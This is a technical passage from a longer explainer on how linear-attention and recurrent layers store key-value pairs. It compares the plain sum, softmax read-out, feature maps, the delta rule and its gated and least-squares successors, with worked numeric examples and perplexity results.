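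The accuracies in the single-layer tests are also the best of several training runs, because the aim was to find out whether a solution exists. They don't measure how reliably training finds one. In pretrained Mamba-2 language models with 370 million to 2.7 billion parameters, recall of random letter strings paired with five-digit numbers also declined as the lists grew. The largest model did best, but the three smaller ones did not rank consistently by size. Koren and colleagues leave open whether the law applies to ordinary text.

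### The best possible matrix

A plain sum is only one way of filling the matrix. Another write rule might choose entries that make more of the crosstalk cancel. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, asked how many pairs the best d×d matrix can hold, regardless of how anyone finds it. In the notation used here, their answer is

n ln n / d² = 1/2

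compared with 1/8 for the plain sum. They obtained it with a method from statistical physics, for a simplified problem in which every key has its own separate set of competing values. Barnfield and colleagues then proved it for the original problem, in which all keys share the same candidates.

Every write rule for linear attention produces a matrix that multiplies the query, so none can beat this threshold on the same task. The plain sum already gets a typical pair right up to the same threshold. For random vectors, a better write rule therefore mainly corrects the minority of pairs that the plain sum gets wrong. The construction in Barnfield and colleagues' proof stores all pairs as a plain sum in most of the coordinates, finds the pairs whose right value loses or wins by too little, and uses a small reserved block of coordinates to correct only those pairs.

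Giorlandino and colleagues describe the same difference in terms of scores. With the optimal matrix, the correct values' scores cluster just above the highest wrong score. With the plain sum, the correct scores vary as widely as the wrong ones, so their average must be twice the highest wrong score for the lowest correct score to exceed it.

For d = 128, the large-matrix formula gives a ceiling of about 1,160 pairs, compared with 350 for a plain sum that recalls every pair correctly. Finite matrices can hold somewhat more than the formula predicts, because its error shrinks very slowly, like 1/ln n. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a correction that would raise the ceiling to about 1,800.

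The setting differs from a working language model in several ways. The weights are optimised on all pairs at once, whereas a recurrent memory receives the pairs one at a time and cannot revisit earlier ones. The number of candidates equals the number of pairs, instead of being fixed by a vocabulary of tens of thousands. The vectors are drawn at random from a normal distribution rather than learned. Giorlandino and colleagues note that the threshold stays the same if the keys vary more in some directions than others, provided they still vary in all of them, because the matrix can compensate. The plain sum cannot compensate, so its crosstalk grows when keys are concentrated in a few directions. With unevenly spread keys, a good write rule could therefore gain more than the factor of four.

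Barnfield and colleagues also consider a memory that only has to rank the right value near the top, not first, which may be enough when later layers refine the result. Their formula for this case has no logarithm. It implies that a 128×128 matrix can place nearly every right value in the top tenth of the candidates with about 4,000 stored pairs, and in the top hundredth with about 2,000.

### Why softmax read-out has less crosstalk

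Suppose a layer has stored 1,000 keys, each a random unit vector with 64 entries, and the query equals one of them. In linear attention, the other 999 values are added to the read-out with weights of about 1/8, positive or negative. If the values are also random unit vectors, the weighted sum of those 999, called crosstalk, has a length of about √(999/64), or four times that of the wanted value.

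Softmax attention exponentiates the same dot products before it adds up the values. If the scores are scaled so that the exact match scores 16, the match contributes e¹⁶, or about 8.9 million. The other 999 scores have a standard deviation of 2, so their exponentials average about 7.4 and total roughly 7,400. The match therefore receives more than 99.9 per cent of the weight, and the crosstalk vector shrinks to about 0.0002 times the length of the wanted value.

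The exponential in softmax attention helps because it acts on each key's score separately. Linear attention sums the key-value pairs into W before it applies the query, so a nonlinear function applied to the output W q can't separate them.

If the entries of the query and the keys have a variance of 1, a matching key scores only about 64/√64 = 8 and gets about 64 per cent of the weight. Doubling the norm of the queries is enough to raise the score to 16.

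Adding more random keys does little harm. Among 1,000 random keys, the closest wrong one typically has a dot product of about 0.39 with the query, and among a million, about 0.56. Even with a million keys, a scale of 32 gives the match over 99.99 per cent of the weight. Near-duplicates are a bigger problem. At a scale of 16, a wrong key with a dot product of 0.9 gets a fifth as much weight as the match, and only a larger scale will reduce that fraction.

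The key-value cache for 1,000 tokens is much larger, however, holding 128,000 numbers to the 64×64 matrix's 4,096. By the refined scaling law, with 32,000 candidates, the 64×64 matrix would recall fewer than 1 per cent of the 1,000 pairs. A matrix with 64 rows and 2,000 columns, the same size as the cache, would recall about 98 per cent. Most of the gap in best-match recall in this example therefore comes from the difference in memory size. But the wider matrix needs keys that spread over 2,000 dimensions, and the layer must produce each one from only 64 numbers.

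### Feature maps as extra room

A feature map φ can supply the additional dimensions. The memory then has one column for each entry of φ(k), so the exact limit is the number of entries instead of d_k. Feature maps differ in how many entries they create and how well they use them.

The 2020 linear transformer uses a function called ELU+1, which adds no dimensions. It changes each entry of a key separately, so 64 entries remain 64. It also makes every entry positive, so no two transformed keys are exactly at right angles. For keys with random entries of mean 0 and variance 1, the transformation raises the average cosine between two keys from 0 to about 0.69. To recover most of the capacity lost to this overlap, a network has to learn keys with many strongly negative entries, which ELU+1 maps close to zero.

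Random features approximate the exponential in the softmax. The method draws m random vectors, takes the dot product of the key with each, and stores the exponentials of the result and its negative, up to a scaling factor, for a total of 2m entries. The suggested m is about d_k ln d_k, or 266 for a 64-entry key. The read-out equals that of the softmax only if m is infinite, and the random draw adds error.

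*Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* proposes the deterministic parameter-free projection (DPFP), a map that uses no randomness. In two dimensions it has four outputs, one for each quadrant. Each output is the product of the two coordinates' absolute values if the key lies in its quadrant, and zero otherwise. The keys (2, 1) and (−1, 3) become (2, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0, 0), which are at right angles, so four keys can be fully separate instead of two. But (2, 1) and (1, 2) both become (2, 0, 0, 0), so the memory returns the same output for both. The extra room helps only if the slow weights learn to place keys in different regions. For longer keys, the map takes the entries of k and −k, sets the negative ones to zero, and multiplies pairs of them. A setting ν determines how many pairs it uses, and the result has 2ν d_k entries.

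*Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the first three terms of the Taylor expansion of the exponential, 1 + s + s²/2, where s is the scaled dot product. The squared term requires 4,096 products for a 64-entry key, which expands the key to a vector of 4,161 entries. In a straightforward implementation, the computation per token grows with the cube of the key's length.

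| Feature map | Entries in φ(k) for a 64-entry key | Entries in W_t with 64-entry values | Tokens in a cache of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or ELU+1 | 64 | 4,096 | 32 |
| DPFP, ν = 1 | 128 | 8,192 | 64 |
| DPFP, ν = 3 | 384 | 24,576 | 192 |
| Random features, m = 266 | 532 | 34,048 | 266 |
| Taylor expansion to the square | 4,161 | 266,304 | 2,080 |

In the example with 1,000 keys and a scale of 16, the Taylor map gives the match a score of 1 + 16 + 128 = 145, compared with 8.9 million for the exponential. The crosstalk is then about as long as the wanted value. That is a quarter of what it was without a feature map, but the matrix is 65 times as large. Random keys with 4,161 independent entries would reduce the crosstalk to half the length of the value. The Taylor map falls short of this partly because almost half of its products are duplicates, such as entry 3 times entry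 5 and entry 5 times entry 3. Until the text reaches 2,080 tokens, the key-value cache takes up less space than the Taylor memory, and softmax attention can read from it with far less crosstalk.

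## The delta rule, which corrects a stored value before writing

Linear attention adds every new pair to the matrix, even when the matrix already holds a value under the same key. Suppose the values are single numbers, so that W is one row, and the key k has length 1. If a model writes the value 5 under k and later the value 2, then W = 5kᵀ + 2kᵀ, and reading with k returns 7. With value vectors, the read-out is v_1 + v_2, and both candidates score about equally well. Since the sum is the same in any order, the matrix doesn't record which value came last. The last value is often the one needed, for instance when a meeting moves from room 5 to room 2 or a program gives a variable a new value.

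*Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* replaces the addition with the delta rule, which has three steps. The layer first reads the value that the matrix returns for the new key:

v_old = W_{t−1} k_t

It then takes the difference between the new value and this old one, v_t − v_old. Finally, it writes that difference under the key, scaled by a number β_t:

W_t = W_{t−1} + β_t (v_t − v_old) k_tᵀ

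In the example, the layer reads 5, computes the difference 2 − 5 = −3 and, with β = 1, writes −3. Reading with k now returns 2. With β = 0.5 it would return 3.5, and with β = 0 the matrix would not change.

The number β_t is the write strength. The layer computes it from the current token's vector, using one extra row of slow weights and a function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The model can therefore learn to write strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. The extra weights total about 16,000 in a model of 40 million. A linear transformer with this update is called a DeltaNet.

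### A gradient step on the squared error

Substituting W_{t−1} k_t for v_old and collecting the terms that contain W_{t−1} gives a compact form:

W_t = W_{t−1}(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged. The first term erases part of what the memory matrix held under k_t, and the second writes the new value.

The same formula follows from asking how to change W so that reading with k_t returns v_t. Half the squared error of the read-out is

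L(W) = ½‖W k_t − v_t‖²

and its gradient with respect to W is (W k_t − v_t) k_tᵀ. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient times a learning rate. One step from W_{t−1} with learning rate β_t gives

W_t = W_{t−1} − β_t (W_{t−1} k_t − v_t) k_tᵀ

which is the delta rule. A DeltaNet layer thus trains its fast weights by gradient descent while it reads, with one training example per token and a learning rate that the slow weights choose.

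Irie and Gershman list plain addition as a gradient descent step too, but on −v_tᵀ W k_t, which falls as the read-out grows in the direction of v_t. The gradient, −v_t k_tᵀ, does not contain W, so addition makes the same change whether the matrix already returns the right value, a wrong one or nothing. The delta rule makes a large change when the error is large and none when the error is zero.

### Why the keys have length 1

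If a key k has length 1, the factor I − β k kᵀ scales k by 1 − β and leaves every vector perpendicular to k unchanged. Applying it to the memory therefore removes a fraction β of the old read-out for k. A write with β = 1 completely replaces the value under k without changing the values under perpendicular keys. A forget gate shrinks the whole matrix, so it also weakens unrelated pairs.

For a key of another length, the factor along k is 1 − β‖k‖². With β = 1 and a key of length 2, it is −3. If the layer wrote the value 5 under such a key in an empty matrix, the read-out would be 20, an error of 15. Writing the same pair again would produce an error of −45, and each further write would triple the size of the error and flip its sign. The errors do not grow only if the factor lies between −1 and 1, and the read-out approaches the new value without overshooting only if the factor lies between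 0 and 1.

The 2021 design made every key entry positive and divided the entries by their sum. This normalization keeps ‖k‖² at or below 1, and the models diverged without it. But it also weakens writes, because a key whose entries sum to 1 has length 1 only if a single entry is non-zero. A key with 64 equal entries has a squared length of 1/64, so even at β = 1 a write corrects only 1/64 of the error.

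Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, instead divided each key by its length. In models with 340 million parameters, this reduced perplexity on Wikipedia text from 31.1 to 28.0, with the feature map unchanged. Perplexity is the usual measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 30 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely words, so lower is better.

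### Adaline, 1960

The rule is much older than its use in fast weights. Widrow and Hoff (1960), in *Adaptive Switching Circuits*, described Adaline, a machine that learned to classify simple shapes. An operator entered a shape on a 4×4 array of toggle switches, each of which sent a signal of +1 or −1. The machine multiplied each of these 16 signals, and one constant signal, by its own adjustable weight and added up the products. A meter showed the difference between this sum and the desired output.

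The operator then changed all 17 weights by the same amount, each in the direction that reduced the error, so that each change removed 1/17 of it. After the last change the error for that shape was zero. The input vector k has 17 entries of +1 or −1, so its squared length is 17, and the procedure amounts to

W ← W + (v − W k) kᵀ / 17

This is the delta rule with β‖k‖² = 1. Widrow and Hoff derived the rule as steepest descent on the squared error, one pattern at a time, and noted that the operator could halve each error instead of removing it.

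Halving each correction slows the learning but makes it more precise. When the shapes are noisy and no setting of the weights fits all of them, full corrections adjust the weights to fit the noise in the latest example. According to Widrow and Hoff's theory, the average squared error then settles 50 per cent above the lowest achievable level. The same formula gives an excess of 25 per cent for half corrections. A DeltaNet's write strength involves the same trade-off, but the network sets it anew for every token.

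An operator could train Adaline on the same patterns repeatedly, but a language model usually processes a text only once. This matters because correcting the error on one pattern can increase the error on another. Widrow and Hoff observed that after the operator corrected the second shape, the error on the first would be small but not necessarily zero.

### What a correction does to overlapping keys

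Take two keys of length 1, k_1 = (1, 0) and k_2 = (0.6, 0.8), whose dot product is 0.6. We want to store the value 1 under k_1 and 0 under k_2. If W starts at zero and β = 1, the first write gives W = (1, 0).

Reading with k_2 now returns 0.6, although nothing has been stored under that key yet. The desired value is 0, so the layer adds (0 − 0.6) × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.36, −0.48), and W becomes (0.64, −0.48). Reading with k_2 then gives 0.384 − 0.384 = 0, but reading with k_1 gives 0.64 instead of 1.

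With addition, adding a value of 0 changes nothing, so W stays at (1, 0). The read-out is correct for the first key, at 1, but it is 0.6 for the second key instead of 0. The delta rule guarantees a correct read-out for the new pair but introduces an error in the old one. Here that error is 0.36, which is smaller than addition's error of 0.6.

The matrix W = (1, −0.75) returns both values exactly, and the delta rule would approach it if the pairs were repeated. After one, two and three passes through both pairs, the read-out for k_1 is 0.64, 0.87 and 0.95. To reach the exact answer in a single pass, the layer would need a record of how earlier keys overlap, which least-squares updates keep.

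Over a long text these small losses add up. Suppose the keys are random vectors of length 1 with d_k = 128, and β is always 1. Each later write removes on average 1/128 of what remains of an older value. About 61 per cent of the original value is left after 64 more writes, 37 per cent after 128 and 2 per cent after 500. In exchange, the crosstalk stops growing with the number of pairs, and the length of the whole read-out levels off at about that of one value.

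With random keys, the delta rule recalls fewer pairs than the plain sum. By a rough calculation for a 128×128 matrix and 32,000 candidates, it reliably recalls only about the last 125 pairs under the best-match standard, compared with about 790 for the plain sum. Lowering the write strength β narrows the gap. If β is tiny at every token, the stored values are so small that the corrections hardly matter, and W is roughly β times the plain sum, which ranks the candidates in the same order. A DeltaNet can therefore learn to behave like linear attention where that works better.

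In a single pass, the delta rule uses the same space differently, favouring recent writes. Yang and colleagues credit it with better memory capacity, but that is a less accurate description here, because the matrix is no larger and the limits that apply to every write rule still hold.

The delta rule can still improve on addition a lot when keys are not random. If all keys share a common component, as they do when a feature map makes every entry positive, addition accumulates every value along that shared direction, while the delta rule repeatedly overwrites what is stored there. The delta rule also helps when keys recur throughout a text, because addition stores a repeated pair again each time, so that it outweighs the others.

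### First tests

*Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* first tested the rule on a rebinding task. Each sequence contained 40 key-value pairs drawn at random from 20 keys and 20 values, with repetition. At the end, the model was given one of the keys and had to return the value most recently paired with it. On average, about 69 per cent of the keys in a sequence occur more than once.

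The memory had more than enough capacity, because the feature map expanded the keys to 128 entries. The additive rule still failed, while the delta rule had the lowest error of the four variants tested and stayed ahead in further runs with up to 200 keys. More training could not have helped the additive rule, because each key and value vector depended only on its own pair, not on where that pair appeared in the sequence. The additive rule therefore produced the same matrix whichever of two values came last. The experiment tests only the ability to overwrite and provides no evidence that the delta rule can hold more pairs.

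The second test was language modelling on WikiText-103, which has 103 million words of Wikipedia articles for training. The smaller models had 40 million parameters and read 256 words at a time, and each of their eight heads per layer used keys with 16 entries. The larger models had 90 million parameters, read 384 words at a time and used keys with 32 entries. Both sizes therefore read many more words at a time than a head can have orthogonal keys.

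| Perplexity on the test articles | 40 million parameters | 90 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Linear transformer, additive rule | 38.3 | 33.0 |
| Linear transformer, delta rule | 35.5 | 31.5 |
| Softmax transformer | 34.1 | 29.6 |

The delta rule closed two thirds of the gap to the softmax transformer at the smaller size and a little under half at the larger one. Another experiment suggests that lack of space was not the additive rule's main problem. When a feature map doubled the length of the keys in the smaller model, perplexity was 38.8 with the additive rule, no better than before, and 35.0 with the delta rule. The paper suggests that predicting ordinary text may depend less on exact retrieval than the artificial tasks do. Perplexity averages over all words, so these results cannot show how much of the improvement came from recall.

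The difference was far larger when the matrix was never reset. The models carried it from each stretch of 384 words to the next, in both training and testing. The additive model's perplexity rose above 260, and the DeltaNet's fell to 29.4. The additive model also kept the normalising division of the original linear transformer, which the DeltaNet omitted. Removing the division from the additive model raised its perplexity further, to above 1,600. In a sum that never stops growing, the old pairs eventually obscure each new one, and the delta rule prevents this.

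The same experiment compared the DeltaNet with Transformer-XL, a softmax transformer that keeps a cache of recent words. With a cache eight times as large as the DeltaNet's matrices, Transformer-XL had a perplexity of 30.1, slightly worse than the DeltaNet's. With a cache 16 times as large, its perplexity was 27.4, better than the DeltaNet's. With a cache the same size as the matrices, its perplexity was 65.5, but this comparison favors the DeltaNet because Transformer-XL had trained with a long cache that was shortened only for the test.

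### Why training was slow, and how chunks made it fast

The delta rule needs little extra computation. In the 2021 implementation, the smaller linear transformer processed 66,000 words per second with addition and 63,000 with the delta rule. But both versions used the slow recurrent form. Linear attention can process a sequence in chunks instead, because every value it writes is available from the start. A DeltaNet writes differences, and can calculate each one only after reading a matrix that contains all earlier writes.

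Three years passed before Yang and colleagues found an efficient way round this. Call the vector that the layer actually writes at token t the correction u_t:

u_t = β_t (v_t − W_{t−1} k_t)

The matrix is then u_1 k_1ᵀ + … + u_t k_tᵀ, a sum of outer products with corrections in place of values. In the example with overlapping keys, the corrections are 1 and −0.6. Linear attention would build the same matrix, (0.64, −0.48), if it used these corrections as its values instead of 1 and 0. A program that had all the corrections could therefore use the fast methods for linear attention without change.

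It can find them without constructing the intermediate matrices. Within a chunk that starts with the matrix W, the read-out at token r consists of what W returns for k_r plus what the earlier corrections in the chunk contribute:

u_r = β_r (v_r − W k_r − Σ_{i<r} (k_iᵀ k_r) u_i)

This is a set of linear equations in which each unknown depends only on those before it, so a program can solve them in order from the top down. The set would be very large for a whole text, but for a chunk of 64 tokens it involves only 2,016 dot products between pairs of keys.

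One obstacle remains, since the equations contain W, which is unknown until the previous chunk is finished. W enters them in a simple way, though, so the solution splits into two parts:

u_r = a_r − W w_r

The vectors a_r are the corrections for a chunk that starts with an all-zero matrix. The vectors w_r come from the same equations with each value replaced by its key. Neither depends on W, so the program can compute both for all chunks in parallel. It then goes through the chunks in order, and for each one it only has to substitute the current W, obtain the corrections and add their outer products with the keys to W.

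The vectors w_r also summarise all the erasing that happens in a chunk. Over two tokens, the old matrix is multiplied by

(I − β_1 k_1 k_1ᵀ)(I − β_2 k_2 k_2ᵀ) = I − w_1 k_1ᵀ − w_2 k_2ᵀ

with w_1 = β_1 k_1 and w_2 = β_2 (k_2 − (k_1ᵀ k_2) w_1). Each further token adds one more term of the same kind. Yang and colleagues took this way of writing such products from a 1985 method in numerical linear algebra, the WY representation. It saves a great deal of storage. With 128-entry keys, keeping a separate product for each of 64 tokens would take about a million numbers, while the vectors w_r take 8,192.

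This method gives the same result as the step-by-step calculation, apart from rounding, and its speed advantage grows with the length of the text and the size of the heads. It allowed Yang and colleagues to train a DeltaNet with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia text was 16.87, compared with 16.85 for a softmax transformer trained on the same data and 17.06 for Mamba.

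Training was still somewhat slower than for gated linear attention, which multiplies the columns of its matrix by forget gates. The entries of that matrix do not affect one another, so a program can divide a large matrix into pieces and process them separately. The delta rule has to read a whole row before it can change any entry in it, which limits the practical size of a head. Yang and colleagues attribute the 1.3-billion-parameter DeltaNet's weaker recall from documents to this limit, since the gated model had twice as large a state. The DeltaNet also performed poorly on texts longer than those it had trained on. They suspect this was because it had no way to let old contents fade, which a forget gate would provide.

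## Forgetting gates and least-squares updates

A forget gate multiplies the memory matrix by a number α_t between 0 and 1 before each write. The layer computes α_t from the current token, as a DeltaNet computes its write strength β_t, so a model can learn to clear the matrix when the topic changes and preserve it otherwise. Most write rules since the delta rule add such a gate, refine the correction, or both.

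*Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) presents several of these rules as changes to one recurrence, and the table below extends that comparison. The table's RWKV-7 formula follows *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (Boesch and Wee, 2026). D_t is a diagonal matrix that gives each column of W its own gate, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

| Rule | W_t | Extra quantities per head |
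|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | W_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ | none |
| Mamba-2 | α_t W_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ | one gate |
| Gated linear attention | W_{t−1} D_t + v_t k_tᵀ | d_k gates |
| DeltaNet | W_{t−1}(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ | one write strength |
| Gated DeltaNet | α_t W_{t−1}(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ | one gate, one write strength |
| Kimi Delta Attention | W_{t−1} D_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ | d_k gates, one write strength |
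| RWKV-7 | W_{t−1}(D_t − (a_t ⊙ r_t) r_tᵀ) + v_t k_tᵀ | d_k gates, a removal key r_t, d_k removal rates a_t |
| DeltaProduct | the DeltaNet update, m times per token | m keys, values and write strengths |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | W_{t−1} D_t (I − (b_t ⊙ k_t) k_tᵀ) + (c_t ⊙ v_t) k_tᵀ | d_k gates, d_k erase strengths b_t, d_v write strengths c_t |
| Preconditioned DeltaNet | W_{t−1} + β_t (v_t − W_{t−1} k_t)(s_t ⊙ k_t)ᵀ | d_k running sums, which determine s_t |
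| MesaLayer | W_{t−1} + (v_t − W_{t−1} k_t) g_tᵀ | a d_k × d_k matrix, which determines g_t |
| MesaNet | C_t (H_t + Λ)⁻¹ | a d_k × d_k matrix H_t |

### How fast a gate erases

With a constant gate α, a pair written t tokens ago keeps a fraction αᵗ of its strength. At α = 0.99, 37 per cent remains after 100 tokens and about 0.6 per cent after 512. At α = 0.999, 60 per cent remains after 512 tokens. A model that has to recall a name from several pages back therefore needs gates extremely close to 1 on almost every token in between.

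In return, the gate limits crosstalk. If every token writes a pair and α is 0.99, the total crosstalk never exceeds that of about 50 pairs at full strength, however long the text is. For a 128×128 matrix and 32,000 candidates, the rough best-match calculation then implies that about the last 140 pairs can be recalled. The best constant gate, about 0.998, raises this to about 290. A plain sum can hold about 790 pairs, but beyond that number it starts to fail on all of them, including the newest, while a gated memory can still recall recent pairs in a text of any length.

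Mamba-2 uses a single gate for the whole matrix. This adds almost no work, because in the parallel form a program only has to multiply each entry in the table of dot products by the product of the gates between the two tokens. Gated linear attention has a separate gate for each column, so one memory can have several time scales. Suppose half the columns have a gate of 0.999 and the other half 0.9. After 100 tokens, a pair whose key lies entirely in the slow columns keeps 90 per cent of its strength, one spread evenly over both halves keeps 45 per cent, and one entirely in the fast columns keeps almost nothing. The slow weights produce the key, and can therefore control how long an item lasts. Separate gates complicate training, because they act on each term inside a dot product, so the program can't apply them after computing it.

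### Gates combined with corrections

A DeltaNet can erase only one direction per token, so it needs at least 128 writes to clear a matrix with 128 columns, while a gate of zero clears it in one step. Gated DeltaNet first shrinks the whole matrix with a gate, then uses the delta rule to correct what remains under the current key. *Gated Delta Networks* (2024), which introduced the model, reports that it learns associations better than Mamba-2 and clears its memory more flexibly than DeltaNet. The gate adds one number per head. However, both the gate and the delta rule favour recent text, as Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) point out in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*.

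Kimi Delta Attention replaces the single gate with one per column. The evidence on whether this improves prediction is mixed. In models with 1.3 billion parameters, Hatamizadeh and colleagues measured a perplexity on Wikipedia text of 16.8 for Kimi Delta Attention and 16.4 for Gated DeltaNet. In *Preconditioned DeltaNet*, Tumma, Loo and Rus (2026) found the reverse order with about a billion parameters, with 17.95 for Kimi Delta Attention and 18.05 for Gated DeltaNet, though they warn against using their results to rank the two designs.

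RWKV-7 also has a gate per column, but it removes old content using a separate vector r_t rather than the key it writes with. This extra freedom can slow training and increase memory use. When Tumma and colleagues ran their own update through a general program for rules of this kind, training was much slower than with a specialised program, and the version with a gate per column ran out of memory at 32,000 tokens.

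DeltaProduct makes several corrections per token and computes a separate key, value and write strength for each, so that one token can change several directions of the matrix. Repeating a correction under the same key would only amount to one larger step, since two steps with β = 0.5 have the same effect as one with β = 0.75. Suppose a text says that Ann has the tickets and later that she gave them to Bob. One step can remove the tickets stored under Ann, and the next can store them under Bob. With m steps per token, the layer does roughly the work of a DeltaNet on a text m times as long.

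### Separate strengths for erasing and writing

In the delta rule, β_t determines both how much old content the layer removes and how much new content it writes. Gated DeltaNet-2 separates the two with an erase gate b_t, which has one entry per key entry, and a write gate c_t, which has one per value entry. The layer reads the old value with b_t ⊙ k_t instead of k_t, so it can leave some columns out when it computes what to remove.

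In the overlapping-key example, W is (1, 0) after the first write, and the second pair has the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value 0. The delta rule reads 0.6 and subtracts it along the new key, which makes recall of the first pair inaccurate. With b = (0, 1), the layer reads only the second column, which is 0, and leaves W unchanged. The first pair is still recalled correctly, but the second key returns 0.6 instead of 0. The gate lets the model trade one error for the other, but doesn't eliminate both.

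Hatamizadeh and colleagues also trained versions with one of the two gates averaged over its entries. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was 15.9 for the full model, 16.1 with the write gate averaged and 16.6 with the erase gate averaged. The write gate probably matters less because a model can already write less by computing a shorter value vector. A version with the same gates but no correction had a perplexity of 16.3, and its accuracy on one test of finding a hidden item in 2,000 tokens fell from 90 to 72 per cent, so the gates alone do not account for the improvement. The full model trains slightly more slowly than Kimi Delta Attention.

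Erasing and writing both still depend on the current key. According to *Erase-then-Delta Attention* (2026), such a layer cannot selectively remove an outdated pair stored under one key, like the tickets under Ann, before it writes under another. The paper's rule uses separate vectors for erasing and writing. *The Query Knows What to Forget* (2026) adds a second erase direction, at right angles to the key, and keeps the update to a single outer product.

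### Least squares

None of these rules keeps a record of how earlier keys overlap. A least-squares memory does, and it chooses the matrix with the smallest total squared error over all pairs so far. It needs two running sums, C = Σ v_i k_iᵀ, which is the matrix of linear attention, and H = Σ k_i k_iᵀ, which records the overlaps. If H has an inverse, the best matrix is

W = C H⁻¹

In the example, the keys are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and the values are 1 and 0. C is (1, 0), and H has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). The inverse of H has rows (1, −0.75) and (−0.75, 2.125), so W = (1, −0.75). This matrix returns both values exactly, and the delta rule only approaches it over repeated passes.

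A layer can also reach this result one token at a time. At the second token, the error is −0.6 under either rule. The delta rule adds this error along the key (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with the first key. Least squares adds it along (0, 1.25), which is at right angles to the first key and still removes the whole error. To find this direction, the layer keeps P, the inverse of H plus a small multiple λ of the identity matrix, and computes

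g_t = P_{t−1} k_t / (1 + k_tᵀ P_{t−1} k_t)

If we add a third pair with key (0, 1) and value 1, its key equals 1.25 times the second key minus 0.75 times the first, so any matrix that recalls the first two pairs exactly returns −0.75 for the third. The least-squares solution is W = (0.58, 0.44), which returns 0.58, 0.70 and 0.44 instead of 1, 0 and 1. The pair that should return 0 has the highest output. The least-squares matrix therefore loses exact recall when the pairs outnumber the key dimensions, as every other matrix does.

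Beyond that point, if the keys are random, least squares reduces crosstalk only slightly. The crosstalk's length relative to the wanted value is √((n − d_k)/d_k), compared with about √(n/d_k) for the plain sum. By the earlier rough calculation, this raises the best-match limit of a 128×128 matrix from about 790 pairs to about 920. The gain can be much larger when the keys cluster in a few directions, because H then differs greatly from a multiple of the identity matrix.

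The MesaLayer of 2024 used the token-by-token method. Each P_t depends on the one before, so the tokens of a text cannot be processed in parallel. Forgetting also makes the calculation unstable, because the update divides P by the gate at each token. At α = 0.99, P grows 170-fold over 512 tokens in any direction in which no new key has a component. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that at 400 million parameters the MesaLayer trained about ten times more slowly than the paper's new version and had 23 per cent higher perplexity, because it could not use forget gates.

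MesaNet keeps C and H as two gated sums, both of which a program can compute in chunks, and never constructs the inverse. For each query q it solves

(H_t + Λ) q* = q

and reads C_t q*. The fixed diagonal matrix Λ ensures that a solution exists, at the price of small errors. With 0.1 on its diagonal, the two read-outs in the example would be 0.87 and 0.07. The solver is the conjugate gradient method, which improves an estimate of q* step by step. MesaNet used 30 steps in training, and each costs about as much as a pass of gated linear attention. Stopping early where the estimate was already good enough reduced the average to about nine without hurting predictions. For square heads, H also doubles the size of the recurrent state.

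With a billion parameters, perplexity on Wikipedia text was 11.73 for DeltaNet, 11.58 for Gated DeltaNet and 11.49 for MesaNet. Adding a gate to the delta rule therefore lowered perplexity more than replacing the gated rule with MesaNet's exact solution did. Von Oswald and colleagues describe MesaNet's solver as stable at any gate setting, while Tumma and colleagues consider it prone to instability in training.

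Preconditioned DeltaNet is an approximation that takes less computation. It tracks only a fading sum of squares for each key entry instead of the whole matrix H, and it scales the written key down in entries that earlier keys have used heavily and up in the others. In the example, if the scales are ½ and 2 and β is set to remove the second pair's error completely, the first pair reads 0.88, compared with 0.64 under the delta rule. This works because the first key lies along an axis. If keys crowd along a diagonal direction, the separate sums don't capture it. Tumma and colleagues found that the main directions of H in a trained DeltaNet were fairly close to the axes, which supports the shortcut. Preconditioning slowed training by about 10 per cent. At the billion-parameter scale, it lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text by only 0.04 for Gated DeltaNet and 0.13 for Kimi Delta Attention.

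### Regression at test time

Wang, Shi and Fox (2025), in *Test-time regression*, derive most of these rules from one problem. Given the pairs so far, find a function m that minimises

½ Σ γ_i ‖v_i − m(k_i)‖²

and apply it to the query. Regression is the statistical term for fitting a function in this way, and it happens at test time because the layer fits a new function to every text it reads. A design then consists of three choices, namely the weights γ_i, the kind of function, and the method of minimisation. With linear functions and equal weights, MesaNet without its gates and Λ solves the problem exactly. Linear attention takes one gradient step from zero on all pairs together, and DeltaNet takes one step on each new pair. Forget gates correspond to weights that fall with age. Softmax attention also fits the scheme, but with a function that averages the stored values near the query and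 therefore needs the whole list of pairs.

Linear attention is the least-squares solution with H replaced by the identity matrix, so it is optimal only if the keys are orthonormal. If the keys are linearly independent, some matrix fits every pair perfectly, and the forgetting weights don't affect the exact least-squares fit. But gated linear attention weakens old pairs from the first token on, even when the memory has room for more pairs.

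A closer fit to the least-squares solution does not always improve recall. Tumma and colleagues prove that for random keys and queries, DeltaNet's output is eventually closer on average to the least-squares output than linear attention's is. Yet for random keys, linear attention's plain sum recalls far more pairs by best match than the delta rule with β = 1. The results are compatible because the plain sum grows with every write, which moves it further from the least-squares matrix without changing how it ranks the candidates. The theorem also concerns queries unrelated to any stored key, while recall uses a stored key as the query.

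The regression problem also treats the keys as fixed, but they are learned during training. If the slow weights learn to make a text's keys orthogonal, the plain sum, the delta rule with β = 1 and least squares without Λ all build the same matrix. The choice of rule matters to the extent that learned keys overlap or recur. When Lindqvist and Orvieto trained small models on MQAR, models with different rules eventually recalled similar numbers of pairs from matrices of the same size, although the gated models took longer to learn.

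## The proof that a fixed-size memory must fail

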